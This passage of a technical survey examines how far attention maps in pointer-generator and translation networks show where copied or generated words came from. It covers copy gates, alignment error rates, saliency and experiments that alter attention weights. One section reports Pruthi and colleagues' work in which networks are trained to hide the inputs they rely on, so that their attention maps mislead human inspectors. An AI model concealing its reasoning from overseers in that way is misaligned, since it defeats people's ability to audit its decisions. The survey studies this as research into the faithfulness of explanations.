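On CNN/DailyMail, the model mostly copied text and generated sentence-final punctuation. Its p_gen averaged 0.204 over all tokens but 0.915 for those that ended a sentence. Of the tokens with a p_gen above 0.95, 92.1% were sentence-final punctuation. Such punctuation made up about 5% of the output but accounted for 22.1% of the total p_gen. Without it, the average falls to about 0.17.

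Wilber and colleagues looked at every run of five tokens that ended with sentence-final punctuation. In the model's summaries, 52% of these runs also appeared in the article, compared with 12% in the human-written ones. So in about half of these cases, the model used its generation route and still reproduced the source. Wilber and colleagues conclude that a high p_gen allows the model to write something new, but that the model rarely does so.

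They also compared p_gen with the uncertainty of each route. They measured uncertainty as entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one word and 1 means it is spread evenly over all the words. The more blurred a column on an attention map is, the higher the entropy on the copy route.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Average p_gen | 0.204 | 0.828 |
| Correlation of p_gen with uncertainty of the generation route | −0.47 | −0.55 |
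| Correlation of p_gen with uncertainty of the copy route | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Variation in p_gen explained by the two uncertainties | 27.4% | 47.6% |
| Variation in p_gen explained by part of speech | 59.3% | 23.0% |
| Variation in p_gen explained by position in the sentence structure | 20.4% | 4.9% |

Both models tended to favour whichever route was more certain. On XSum, treating sharp columns of the map as copies and blurred ones as generated words would therefore give a rough estimate of the gate. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation of 0.12 is too weak for this to be useful, because the model kept copying even when its attention was spread out.

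The type of word is a better guide on CNN/DailyMail. Proper nouns, numbers and currency symbols were associated with copying, and full stops, commas and colons with generation. This fits the usual practice of reading a table map mainly for its names and dates. But all the measures combined left about a third of the variation in p_gen unexplained, so the type of word is no substitute for the gate's actual value.

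The gate depends heavily on the training data. One well-known pointer-generator mostly copies, but a model trained on XSum had an average p_gen of 0.828, so it generated most of its text and copied mainly names and parts of quotations. In one summary, p_gen dropped when the model wrote "smiler", the name of a rollercoaster.

### Forcing the model to generate

Wilber and colleagues then overrode the gate of the CNN/DailyMail model. They chose a minimum value p_min and replaced p_gen with

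p*_gen = p_min + (1 − p_min) × p_gen

This is the same as multiplying the copy gate g by 1 − p_min. Setting p_min to 0.75 cuts the gate to a quarter of its value, and setting it to 1 closes the copy route.

One test article was about the footballer Raheem Sterling, who had said he wasn't ready to sign a new contract and had "managed just six goals this season". With p_min at 0.25 or 0.50, the first two sentences of the summary stayed the same, but the third now repeated the second. At 0.75, the model replaced "contract" with "deal" and "managed" with "scored", but it also added a false sentence saying Sterling had scored three goals. At 1, the model no longer mentioned Sterling. It invented a match between two Manchester clubs and described an unnamed 19-year-old, although Sterling was 20.

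Wilber and colleagues used the experiment to test how well the model could paraphrase, and concluded that it could do little more than swap in synonyms. The experiment is also useful evidence about copying. With copying disabled, the model still ended two sentences with "goals this season", a phrase from the article that it can't have copied. The phrase may be common in sports reports in the training data, or attention to the article may have influenced the model's choice of words through the context vector. An attention map of this summary would look normal, with a brightest word at every step, even though the model copied nothing.

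Names, however, seemed to need the copy route. In one article's summary, closing the route left unknown-word placeholders where names should have been. This evidence comes from a few articles that the researchers read by eye. The network had also always trained with its copy route, so the results don't show how well a network trained only to generate would do.

### Teaching the gate when to copy

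Researchers can train the gate with labels instead of letting it develop by itself. The labels usually come from a rule, because very few datasets mark which words a writer copied. Choi and colleagues list nine earlier copy models, and five of them, including the one from Gulcehre's group, train the gate explicitly.

They tried two rules of their own. Under the first, force-copy, the gate learns to open whenever the next word of the reference text also appears in the source. Under the second, force-copy-unk, it learns to open only if that word is also outside the vocabulary. Both methods replace the usual loss on the mixed probability with a sum of three losses:

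loss = −log P_vocab(w) − log A(w) + gate loss

The first term trains the vocabulary softmax to produce the word, the second trains attention to find it in the source, and the third trains the gate to follow the rule.

Choi and colleagues compared both methods with a pointer-generator on CNN/DailyMail. The last two columns show the percentages of the summaries' single words and four-word sequences that don't occur in the article.

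| | Average copy gate | New words | New four-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force-copy | 0.848 | 0.03% | 12.36% |
| Pointer-generator | 0.773 | 0.25% | 16.85% |
| Force-copy-unk | 0.018 | 0.28% | 19.54% |
| Human-written summaries | n/a | 16.99% | 82.38% |

The average gate fell from 0.848 to 0.018, but more than 99% of the words still appeared in the article. All three models copied almost everything if matching words count as copies, but force-copy-unk copied almost nothing according to its gate. This result clearly shows that a match between output and input is poor evidence of whether a model copied or generated a word.

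Low gates didn't make the model inaccurate. In a test on basketball reports generated from tables of statistics, Choi and colleagues checked the numbers automatically against the table. Force-copy-unk never had a gate above 0.5 for a number, because the numbers were in its vocabulary, and 83.7% of its numbers were correct. The pointer-generator was right for 80.4% of the numbers with a gate above 0.5 and 77.6% of the rest. (Choi and colleagues sorted the numbers by gate and not by copy share, so some in the first group may still have owed most of their probability to the vocabulary.)

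Choi and colleagues call this "copy-like generation" and attribute it to the attention loss, which trains the model to look up a value in the table even when it will generate that value from the vocabulary. This is the most awkward case for anyone reading a map, because training concentrates attention on the cell that contains the output word. The map would look like a perfect record of copying even though nearly all the probability would come from the vocabulary. The cell may well have supplied the number through the context vector, in which case the map would correctly show where the information came from but wrongly suggest that the copy mechanism produced the output.

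Labels also change what the gate means. Under the force-copy rule, "the" counts as a copy whenever the article contains "the", so a high gate at "the" shows only that the network learned the rule. A gate trained without labels is easier to interpret, because it opens only as far as copying helps predict the text. Training without labels needn't hurt performance. Godey and Artzi compared their head with an older design that has no gate and rescores words from the context wherever it can. Their head had a perplexity of 15.85, against 16.19 for the best version of the older design, though the designs differ in other ways.

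### What to publish beside a map

For a pointer-generator, an attention map also needs to show the gate g and the vocabulary probability P_vocab of the output word at each step. From these and the attention weights, a reader can calculate the word's total probability and its copy share. Also printing the copy share under each word would save the reader the arithmetic. The numbers have to come from the run that produced the sentence, and rounding them is harmless except where the gate is close to 0 or 1.

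See and colleagues already shade each word of some sample summaries by its gate value, p_gen, and Wilber and colleagues plot p_gen under each word along with the uncertainty of both routes. Neither display includes P_vocab for the chosen word, so a reader can't calculate the copy share.

Multiplying each column of the map by its gate before colouring it would also help, because the squares would then show copy probabilities. In the invented example, the square for "ned kelly" at "acted" would fade from 0.7 to 0.14. The original map is still worth printing next to this one, because the model uses the unmultiplied weights to compute the context vector.

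Other designs need slightly different numbers. CopyNet's shared softmax gives the copied and generated parts of each word's probability directly. Godey and Artzi's head has a second control, called a sink, which makes the model generate from the vocabulary when no earlier word is suitable. The effective gate is the probability of the copy token multiplied by one minus the probability of the sink. In their smallest model, the copy token averaged 0.210 and the sink 0.567, which gives an effective gate of 0.091. Reporting only the copy token's probability would more than double the apparent amount of copying. If the gate was trained on labels, the caption should state the rule used to assign them.

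## Whether the highlighted cell is the source of the word

If the gate and the vocabulary probability show that a network copied "2003" from a table, a reader of its attention map may also want to know which cell the word came from. Most of the evidence on whether attention maps highlight the right input word comes from machine translation, where researchers can compare a map with a word alignment, a record of which input word corresponds to which output word. The two often differ, but some of the reasons don't apply to copying.

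### Attention and word alignments in translation

Before neural networks took over, translation systems relied on statistical programs that infer alignments from large collections of translated sentences. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, used one of these programs, fast-align, to check the attention of recurrent translation networks. They aligned each network's input with its own output and calculated two scores. The match score is the share of output words for which the input word with the most attention is also fast-align's choice. The second score is the average share of attention that falls on fast-align's choice. (If fast-align linked an output word to several input words, all of them had to top the attention ranking to count as a match. Output words that it linked to nothing didn't count.)

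| Translation direction | Match score | Attention on fast-align's choice |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In five of the six translation directions Koehn and Knowles tested, the brightest source word was, 72.5% to 78.0% of the time, the one fast-align had aligned with the output word. From German to English, the figure was only 14.9%. In the German–English map they print, every bright square seems to be one position away from where it should be. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch. They call the result an outlier, but they had seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

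A network can work well even if its map highlights the wrong words. The displaced map looks as orderly as a correct one, so a reader who didn't know German would have no reason to distrust it.

The other five match scores are harder to judge, because fast-align makes mistakes too. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, gives the standard measure of such mistakes, the alignment error rate. It compares a set of proposed links A with the links that human annotators marked as sure (S) or at least possible (P):

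AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

The vertical bars count links, and every sure link is also a possible one. Suppose a program proposes 10 links and the annotators marked 8 links as sure. If the proposals include 6 of the sure links and one more that is only possible, the error rate is 1 − (6 + 7) / (10 + 8), or about 28%. Fast-align has a similar error rate, 28.4%, on a hand-aligned German–English test set, so some of the disagreements in the table may be fast-align's errors.

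Not every disagreement between attention and human alignment is a fault in the network. Koehn and Knowles point out that a network translating a verb may also attend to its subject and object, which can determine what the verb means. Li describes a study by Ghader and Monz in which recurrent networks predicted nouns better when their attention was closer to the human alignment. The link was weaker for verbs, although the networks translated verbs more accurately on average. This is mildly encouraging for copy maps, since copied words are mostly names and numbers.

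### Information that moves between positions

The networks that Koehn and Knowles tested, like that of Bahdanau and colleagues, mix information from the whole sentence into every encoder vector, which could explain the displaced map. If the vector at position 5 carried enough information about the word at position 4, the decoder could translate the fourth word from that vector. The map would then correctly show which vectors the decoder used but would mislead anyone who took each vector to stand for one word. Koehn and Knowles didn't test this explanation.

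Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, estimated how much this mixing matters in transformers that transcribe or translate speech. They blanked out random parts of each recording thousands of times and measured how the output probabilities changed, to map which moments mattered for each output word. They then made a second map by doing the same with the encoder's vectors. Mixing in the encoder can make attention disagree with the first map but not with the second, because the second starts from vectors that the encoder has already mixed.

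When Papi and colleagues averaged attention over all layers, it had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.63 with the first map, depending on the model and task, and 0.52 to 0.75 with the second. The correlation with the second map was always higher, by 0.03 to 0.18, so mixing explains part of the mismatch but leaves much of it unexplained. Papi and colleagues describe these correlations as the percentage of relevance that attention captures, but this overstates the match, because a correlation of 0.63 means that two maps share only about 40% of their variance.

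### Attention on full stops and end markers

Transformers often put attention on tokens that contribute almost nothing. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a German–English transformer and compared its attention with 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs. For many English words, the model put the highest weight on the German sentence's final punctuation mark or the hidden end-of-input marker.

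They read each word's alignment in two ways. Using the attention at the step that outputs the word, they found that these two tokens accounted for 60.6% of the errors. Using the attention at the next step, where the decoder receives the word as input, they found that the tokens accounted for 38.7%.

A token with a high attention weight contributes little if its value vector is short. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the network from five random starting points, and each time either the punctuation mark or the end marker had a value vector close to zero. If the end marker receives a weight of 0.80 and its value vector is zero, the real words can influence the head's output only through the remaining 0.20. The decoder adds this output to its representation of the English words so far, so those English words then have more influence on what comes next.

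Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that the network uses the empty token to control how much it relies on the source. In one sentence, the German is hardly needed to predict "gentlemen" after "ladies and", and at that word the network attends mostly to the final tokens. To measure the influence of each language, they added a little random noise to either the German words or the earlier English words and recorded how much the output probability varied. The word "gentlemen" depended heavily on the earlier English words.

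Across the test set, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words had more than half of their attention on the final tokens. The figure was 16% for proper nouns and 6.8% for numbers, so the problem is smaller for the kinds of words that networks usually copy.

On this view, the "errors" are wrong as alignments but still show how the model balances its inputs. The argument is plausible, and the near-zero value vectors support it well. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't change the attention weights to see whether the balance shifted, so their evidence doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's full title that the weights "largely explain model predictions".

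The finding also suggests correcting for this by ignoring the final tokens and taking the brightest remaining word. This lowered the error rate from 47.7% to 39.3% for attention at the output step, and from 29.8% to 23.5% for attention at the next step. The network often attended to the right word too, but with a lower weight.

### Rival words and one map

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, raise a problem that would remain even if the encoder didn't mix information between tokens and every token had a useful value vector. Two translations of the same sentence can begin identically and then continue with different words, each corresponding to a different source word. The decoder computes its attention before it chooses between these words, so both have the same map, and the brightest source word in that map can't be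 the right one for both.

Their alternative, saliency, takes the gradient of the output word's probability with respect to each source word's vector and multiplies it by that vector, so rival output words get different maps. They also averaged the result over 30 copies of the input with random noise added, because gradients can be erratic. The table shows error rates on the hand-aligned German–English set when the networks had to reproduce the human translation.

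| Network | Attention | Saliency | Saliency averaged over noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5% | 33.1% | 27.3% |
| Recurrent | 42.8% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
| Transformer | 53.4% | 77.7% | 36.4% |

Taking the output word into account isn't enough by itself, since plain saliency does this and was still much worse than attention for the transformer. With averaging, saliency did better than attention in all three networks, and in the convolutional one it was slightly better than fast-align. So the network had learned good alignments that its attention map didn't show. The transformer's attention was the most concentrated of the three but had the most errors, so a concentrated map isn't necessarily accurate.

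A simpler way to take account of the output word is to use the attention from one step later. The decoder receives each word it writes as input at the next step, so the attention then can depend on that word. Chatterjee, Sarawagi and Jyothi (2022), in *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding*, call an alignment "prior" if it comes from attention before the word is known and "posterior" if it comes from attention afterwards. They credit the one-step shift to Chen and colleagues. In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's comparison, the shift accounts for the difference between the error rates of 47.7% and 29.8%.

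The later map aligns words more accurately, but it is weaker evidence of why the network chose the word, because the network computed those weights after making the choice. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore used the earlier map for their analysis, despite its higher error rate.

Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the delay by adding a small attention module that receives the decoder's state and the word it has just chosen. They train this module on alignment labels while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The module aligned words better than the best earlier method in seven of ten translation tasks. But it learns to find the corresponding source word, which may not be the one the network relied on.

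### Working backwards from a copied word

The one-step shift would be a mistake in a pointer-generator. The model uses the attention weights at step t to copy the word at step t, so a map shifted to step t + 1 would show the source of the next word. Bayes' theorem is a better way to use the output word.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Latent Alignment in Text Summarization by Generalizing the Pointer Generator*, apply the theorem to a standard pointer-generator and to a version of their own that can edit the word it points to. An ordinary copy route can't produce "closes" from "closure". Their model adds a learned vector to the vector for "closure" and turns the sum into probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. If q(w | xᵢ) is the probability that source word xᵢ becomes output word w, the share of w that comes from position i is

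αᵢ q(w | xᵢ) / [α₁ q(w | x₁) + … + αₙ q(w | xₙ)]

In their example, the model's attention is divided between "announced" and "closure" before it writes "closes". Suppose "announced" has a weight of 0.50 and a 0.01 probability of turning into "closes", while "closure" has a weight of 0.40 and a probability of 0.60. Multiplying weight by probability gives 0.005 for "announced" and 0.24 for "closure". If the other source words contribute nothing, "closure" accounts for 98% of the probability of "closes", even though "announced" is brighter on the map.

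Shen and colleagues marked the correct source words by hand in 100 pairs of news texts and summaries. They then counted how often each method's top choice was correct.

| Model | Before the word is known | After the word is known |
|---|---|---|
| Attention without copying | 0.361 | n/a |
| Pointer-generator | 0.435 | 0.512 |
| Pointer-generator that can edit | 0.533 | 0.628 |

Knowing the word helped both models, but even the better one was wrong more than a third of the time. The test covers every summary word with a counterpart in the source, including inflected forms and paraphrases that an ordinary pointer-generator can only generate from its vocabulary. It therefore doesn't measure how often a copy map identifies the source of a copied word.

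### A displaced map on the copy route

The copy route is less vulnerable to all of these problems, though the argument rests on the design of the networks, not on an experiment.

If a pointer-generator had a displaced map like the German–English one, then at the first step of the earlier example it would put nearly all its weight on "ned kelly" instead of "abe forsythe". With the gate almost fully open, it would copy "ned kelly" and begin the sentence with the wrong name. In a translation network, later layers can learn to find one word's information in its neighbour's vector, but the copy route has no later layers and just looks up the word in the attended cell.

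Training would also discourage the displacement, because the loss for a rare name rewards attention on the cell that contains it.

Table2Seq has further protection on the generation route, because Bao and colleagues designed its encoder to keep the columns separate. Not all pointer-generators have this protection. The ones Shen and colleagues tested read the source in both directions, so their generation route can still mislead a reader as the translation networks did.

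Attention on an empty token is also less of a problem, because a weight on a full stop can copy only a full stop. To attend to the full stop while producing a different word, the network has to close the gate. Table2Seq has no full stop or end marker among its cells, so even when a step needs nothing from the table, attention must go to a column or the caption. This may be another reason why the "ned kelly" square is dark at "acted".

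An attention map can give weight to several competing words, but on the copy route each weight supports only the word in its own cell. If "2003" has a weight of 0.50 and "2004" has 0.45, both are candidates. If beam search selects "2004" and the network copied it, the source is the cell containing "2004", even though the cell containing "2003" is brighter. The source of a copied word is therefore the cell that contains the word, which may not be the brightest one.

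An attention map is less useful for finding the source of a copied word than it seems. When the word appears in only one cell, the reader can find the source by looking at the table. The map can add information only when the word appears in several cells, and then the copy formula doesn't show which one the network used.

### Values that appear in more than one cell

Tables often repeat values. A film may win an award in the year of its release, or a footballer may have as many goals as assists. Because the pointer-generator of See and colleagues adds up the weights on identical cells, its output can't show which cell the word was copied from. If "2003" has a weight of 0.50 under "released" and 0.45 under "award year", the model combines them into a single weight of 0.95 for "2003".

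Bayes' theorem doesn't identify the source here. Both cells contain the word, so q is 1 for each, and the formula only rescales the weights to 53% and 47%. A pointer-generator doesn't select one cell, just as it doesn't select between copying and generating, so a 53% share doesn't make a cell the source.

The difference matters even when the sentence is correct. If a network writes that a film came out in 2003 while attending mainly to the award year, it is right by luck. It could give the wrong date for a film that won its award the year after its release.

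Training on rows with repeated values doesn't teach the network which cell to prefer, at least through the copy route. The loss for a word outside the vocabulary depends only on the gate and on A, the total weight on the matching cells. Differentiating −log A with respect to the attention scores shows that training pushes up the score of matching cell i in proportion to

αᵢ(1 − A) / A

With weights of 0.60 and 0.20 on the two cells, A is 0.80 and the pushes are 0.15 and 0.05. The cell that already has more weight gets the stronger push, whether or not it is the source of the word.

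The network can still learn from other rows which cell to copy from. When the release year and the award year differ, attending to the wrong one produces the wrong number and raises the loss. A network that has learned from such rows to attend to the cell under "released" may well do so when the two years are the same. This is the best reason to trust a map in which one of the duplicate cells is clearly brighter, but it requires that the network can tell the cells apart.

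Table2Seq can usually distinguish two cells that hold the same value, because the header is part of each column's vector. But all unfamiliar headers share one symbol, so two columns with the same value and unfamiliar headers have identical vectors. Their attention weights must then be equal, and the map can't highlight one cell over the other.

Bao and colleagues don't explain how Table2Seq handles a value that appears in more than one column. Their formula refers to the column that contains the word, as if there were only one. The model also passes that column's header to the next step, so the choice of column could affect the rest of the sentence.

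Saliency can have a similar problem. Two occurrences of a word normally share one stored vector, so a gradient with respect to that vector merges their effects. Ding and colleagues avoid this by giving each occurrence its own copy of the vector, so they can compare the two. For a table, a more direct check is to change one of the duplicate values and see whether the output changes with it.

### Linking each phrase to one record

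A network can also choose a source before it writes. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation via Jointly Learning the Segmentation and Correspondence* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that describes a set of records such as "Food: French" and "Near: riverside". The model chooses a record, writes a phrase about it, then chooses another. During each phrase, the attention weights on all other records are zero.

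Because the model can copy only from the chosen record, the copy probabilities of two records with the same value are no longer added together. If it chooses "released" and copies "2003", the source is the "released" record, even if "award year" has the same value. A special null record covers phrases such as "it is". Its context vector is zero, so it works much like the end marker in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's transformer, except that the designers added it for this purpose.

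The training data doesn't specify which phrase belongs to which record. The model therefore considers every way of dividing a sentence into phrases and assigning each phrase to a record. The probability of one such arrangement is the product, over its phrases, of

P(record | text so far) × P(phrase | record, text so far)

and training raises the sum over all arrangements. A method called dynamic programming makes this manageable by reusing the results for shorter stretches of text.

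If the phrases are too long, the model may assign all of "is a French pub" to the "Food" record, although "pub" belongs to the "EatType" record. To discourage this, Shen and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the expected number of phrases close to the number of records.

Shen and colleagues compared the new model with an ordinary pointer-generator and had people check the outputs for facts that contradicted the input. On 120 restaurant descriptions, the checkers found 15 wrong facts from the pointer-generator and none from the new model. On 140 texts about a wider range of subjects, they found 43 from the pointer-generator and 26 from the new model. In one restaurant description, the pointer-generator wrote "low-priced" when the record gave the price as moderate. Its attention was on other records when it wrote "low", and Shen and colleagues concluded that it was mostly following familiar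 wording and not the data.

A drop in wrong facts doesn't prove that every link is right. Shen and colleagues also tried a version that had to cover every record before it could finish. It still left out three facts in the restaurant test, each time because it had linked a record to a full stop and so counted the record as covered.

The links also guarantee less for generated words than for copied ones. The encoder joins all the records into one sequence and reads it in both directions, so the vectors for "Food" may contain information about "Near", and the decoder's state carries information from earlier phrases. If the model copies "French" while writing about "Food", the word must come from the "Food" record, but if it generates "French" from its vocabulary, the information could have come from another record.

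## Whether the output depends on where attention falls

A network can attend to the right cell at the right step and write a word it would have written wherever it attended. To check this, researchers override the attention weights and see whether the word changes. Text classifiers often kept the same label when researchers altered these weights, but a classifier picks from a few labels, while a decoder picks from thousands of words. The closest tests to a copying decoder come from machine translation and artificial copying tasks, and the networks tested had attention but no copy mechanism.

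### Contradictory weights in translation

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a network translating a German sentence about opening up some material to the public. When the network wrote "accessible", it was attending mostly to "verfügbar", the word it was translating. The researchers then set the weight on "verfügbar" to zero and gave the highest weight to "alle" ("everyone"), and the network still wrote "accessible".

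They repeated the test for every word of a German–English test set, about 139,000 output tokens. The network was recurrent, with one set of attention weights per step. They altered one step at a time and left the rest of the translation as it was, so a changed word couldn't affect later ones.

Three of their alterations contradict the original map: shuffling the attention weights so that a different source word has the largest weight, making all the weights equal, and removing the largest weight and rescaling the others. Four other alterations measured how sensitive the network was to its attention weights in general. The table shows how often the network still wrote the same word. Function words are words like "the" and "is" that have little meaning of their own. Here they also include punctuation and the hidden token that ends a sentence. All other words are content words.

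| Altered weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Brightest word removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| All zero | 9% | 0% |
| Everything on the last encoder vector | 20% | 2% |
| Everything on the brightest word | 71% | 83% |
| Brightest word unchanged, others equal | 86% | 86% |

For 68% of function words and 21% of content words, at least one contradictory set of weights produced the same word. About two-thirds of the output words were function words, so this happened for a little over half of all tokens.

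Both figures are lower bounds. Even if all three sets of weights tried for a word fail to preserve it, one of the infinitely many untried sets might do so and thus provide a contradictory map. Moradi and colleagues therefore consider attention even less reliable than their figures suggest.

The content-word results also show that the network depended on its attention. Removing the brightest word's weight changed 85% of content words. This figure is the measured result of one specific change, not a bound. An exhaustive search might find an odd mixture of weights that restores many of these words, but they would still have changed when the brightest word lost its weight. Keeping only the brightest position preserved 83% of content words. At least two-thirds of content words must therefore have changed without the brightest position and stayed the same with only that position.

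The example of "accessible" is therefore unusual for a content word. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone can't reliably explain the network's decisions. That is a fair conclusion for function words, but for content words the brightest position usually mattered a great deal. (It is a position and not strictly a word, since this encoder also mixes information from the whole sentence.)

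### Words that the decoder can guess

The network still produced the end-of-sentence token under contradictory attention weights in 94% of the token's 6,748 occurrences. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier research finding that translation networks have internal units that track length, and they suggest that these units trigger the token. An attention map is therefore unlikely to show why a translation stopped too early.

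Some content words were nearly as robust. "Course" survived in 87% of cases and "states" in 73%, probably because the decoder had just written "of" or "united". The earlier pieces of a name can also help the decoder predict the later ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked at the surname "Burtone", which their translation network wrote in three pieces. The first piece depended almost entirely on the German sentence, while the later ones also drew on the pieces already written. Tests of copied names should therefore use the first piece, since the decoder may be able to predict the rest.

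Setting every weight to zero had a much larger effect than moving the weights. Only commas stayed the same, so even the end-of-sentence token depended on a nonzero context vector, although it hardly mattered which position the vector came from. Moradi and colleagues think the commas stayed the same because the decoder can predict them so well from its own output. But the 9% of function words that stayed the same comes to about 8,500 tokens, and the network wrote 8,582 commas in total, so nearly every comma stayed the same. This could also mean that the network writes a comma at almost any step when its context vector is zero. That never happens in normal use, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary translation.

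Altering the weights at only one step also makes the output more likely to stay the same, because the decoder still has a correct translation up to that point. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights at every step of an English–German network, and its BLEU score on a set of image captions fell from 31.3 to 1.6. Each wrong word became part of the input to the next step, so errors could build up. The network as a whole therefore can't translate without properly directed attention, but the single-step test is more relevant to a claim about one square of a map.

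### Training a network to depend on its attention

A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021), counted the words that changed under all three contradictory alterations. In German-to-English translation, 76% of content words and 32% of function words changed. Numbers changed more often than any other word type, at 84%, compared with 63% for nouns and 13% for particles. This is encouraging for copy maps because numbers are among the words that networks most often copy, although the study doesn't separate names from other nouns.

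The researchers then tried to increase this dependence. They first trained the network as usual, then continued with an extra term in the loss:

log P(original word | altered weights)

Training lowers the loss, so the network learns to give its original word a low probability when the attention weights are wrong. The share of words that changed under all three alterations rose to 89% for content words and 86% for function words. Translation quality didn't suffer, as BLEU went from 24.85 to 25.21. How much a decoder depends on its attention is therefore partly a result of training and not fixed by its design.

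The tests used the same alterations as the training, so they somewhat overstate the network's improvement. But the effect carried over to other alterations. Training against shuffled weights alone raised the share of function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%. A more serious limitation is that a network could pass these tests just by being sensitive to any change in the weights. A word that changes whenever the weights do depends on them, but its information need not have come from the position with the largest weight.

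Moradi and colleagues also trained a network to concentrate its attention on fewer words. This roughly halved the spread of its attention weights, but the share of content words that changed stayed at 76%, so a sharp attention map is not evidence that the output depends on it.

### A copying task with attention pushed away

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained networks to hide which words they were using, by penalising attention to the words the task required. Their simplest task for a decoder was to copy a random sequence of up to 32 symbols, drawn from a set of 1,000. Because the task is copying, we know exactly which input symbol each output symbol should come from. The network had no copy mechanism, so it had to generate each symbol from its vocabulary, using the information that attention brought into the context vector.

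The penalty added to the loss at each step was

−λ log(1 − a)

where a is the attention on the needed symbol and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is about 4.6 when a is 0.99 and 0.31 when a is 0.27, and it approaches zero as a does.

The team also tested networks on swapping each pair of neighbouring symbols, reversing the sequence, and translating from English to German. Each entry in the table gives the accuracy in per cent (or the BLEU score for translation), followed by the percentage of attention on the needed symbol or word. For translation, the team used the alignment program fast-align to determine which words were needed.

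| Network | Copying | Swapping pairs | Reversing | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 99.9 / 98.8 | 100.0 / 94.5 | 100.0 / 94.1 | 24.4 / 20.6 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 100.0 / 27.3 | 99.9 / 24.4 | 100.0 / 27.6 | 23.7 / 7.0 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 92.9 / 0.02 | 99.8 / 0.03 | 99.8 / 0.01 | 20.6 / 1.1 |
| Equal weights | 93.8 / 5.2 | 97.8 / 5.2 | 88.1 / 4.7 | 18.5 / 5.9 |
| No attention | 84.1 / 0 | 96.4 / 0 | 84.1 / 0 | 14.9 / 0 |

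With the weaker penalty, the network copied perfectly with only 27.3% of its attention on the needed symbol. That symbol may still have received more attention than any other, so the result is less contradictory than it sounds. Under the stronger penalty, the needed symbol received almost no attention, and the network still copied 92.9% of symbols correctly. But a network with equal attention weights did slightly better, at 93.8%, so misdirected attention was no better for copying than uniform attention. The results for swapping and reversing are more striking, because the network performed both tasks almost perfectly while its attention map pointed to the wrong symbols.

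Pruthi and colleagues identified several ways the information still reached the decoder. The encoder was recurrent and read the sequence in both directions, so the vectors at neighbouring positions could also contain a symbol's identity. Some networks had attention maps displaced by one or two positions, much like Koehn and Knowles's German–English map. Others put all their attention on the first encoder vector, which can contain information about the whole sequence because the backward half of the encoder reads that position last. The workaround a network learned depended on its random starting point.

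Even with their attention switched off, a few of these networks beat the one trained without attention. Attention can therefore help a network learn a task that it later performs without attention.

A classifier that processed each word separately couldn't mix information between words, so the vectors of the penalised words grew longer during training instead. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. To confirm the difference between this encoder and a recurrent one, Pruthi and colleagues took classifiers that identified a person's gender from the pronouns in a biography and set the attention weights on the pronouns to zero. The recurrent classifier was still right more than 99% of the time, while the one that processed words separately fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

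Three graduate students failed to detect the deception when they looked at maps from networks that predicted whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, partly from the person's gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention maps, and none when they saw manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 out of 4.

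All of these networks produced misleading attention maps because they were trained to. Ordinary training put 98.8% of the attention on the symbol being copied, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary maps usually mislead. But it does mean that one can't trust a map without knowing how the network was trained.

A copy route would make the trick much harder for rare words. If a name is outside the vocabulary and stands in one cell, its probability is g × a, so the network can't write it without attending to it. With the gate fully open, the loss for the name plus the penalty is

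−log a − λ log(1 − a)

which is smallest when a = 1 / (1 + λ). Even with λ at 1, the network does best by keeping half its attention on the name, while Pruthi's network kept 0.02% on the symbol it needed. For a word in the vocabulary, however, the network could close the gate and use the same workarounds as before. All 1,000 symbols in the copying task were in the vocabulary.

### Moving the weights in a copy mechanism

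In both papers, Moradi and colleagues left copy mechanisms for future work. In a pointer-generator, the formula partly shows how the output depends on attention. In the earlier case, where "2003" has an attention weight of 0.60, a gate of 0.50 and a P_vocab of 0.40, copying contributes 0.30 to the word's probability and generation contributes 0.20. If the gate and the generation route stay fixed, moving all the attention off "2003" removes the copied part and leaves 0.20. The word therefore loses 60% of its probability, which is the same as its copy share.

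Whether the network writes a different word depends on where the weight goes. Suppose the row has four other cells, each with a weight of 0.10 and a word outside the vocabulary. If "ned kelly" receives the whole 0.60, its weight rises to 0.70 and its probability to 0.35, so the network writes "ned kelly" instead of "2003". If the four cells share the 0.60 equally, each has a weight of 0.25 and a probability of 0.125. The network then still writes "2003", which has a probability of 0.20, unless another vocabulary word has a higher one. The probability of "2003" falls by 0.30 in both cases.

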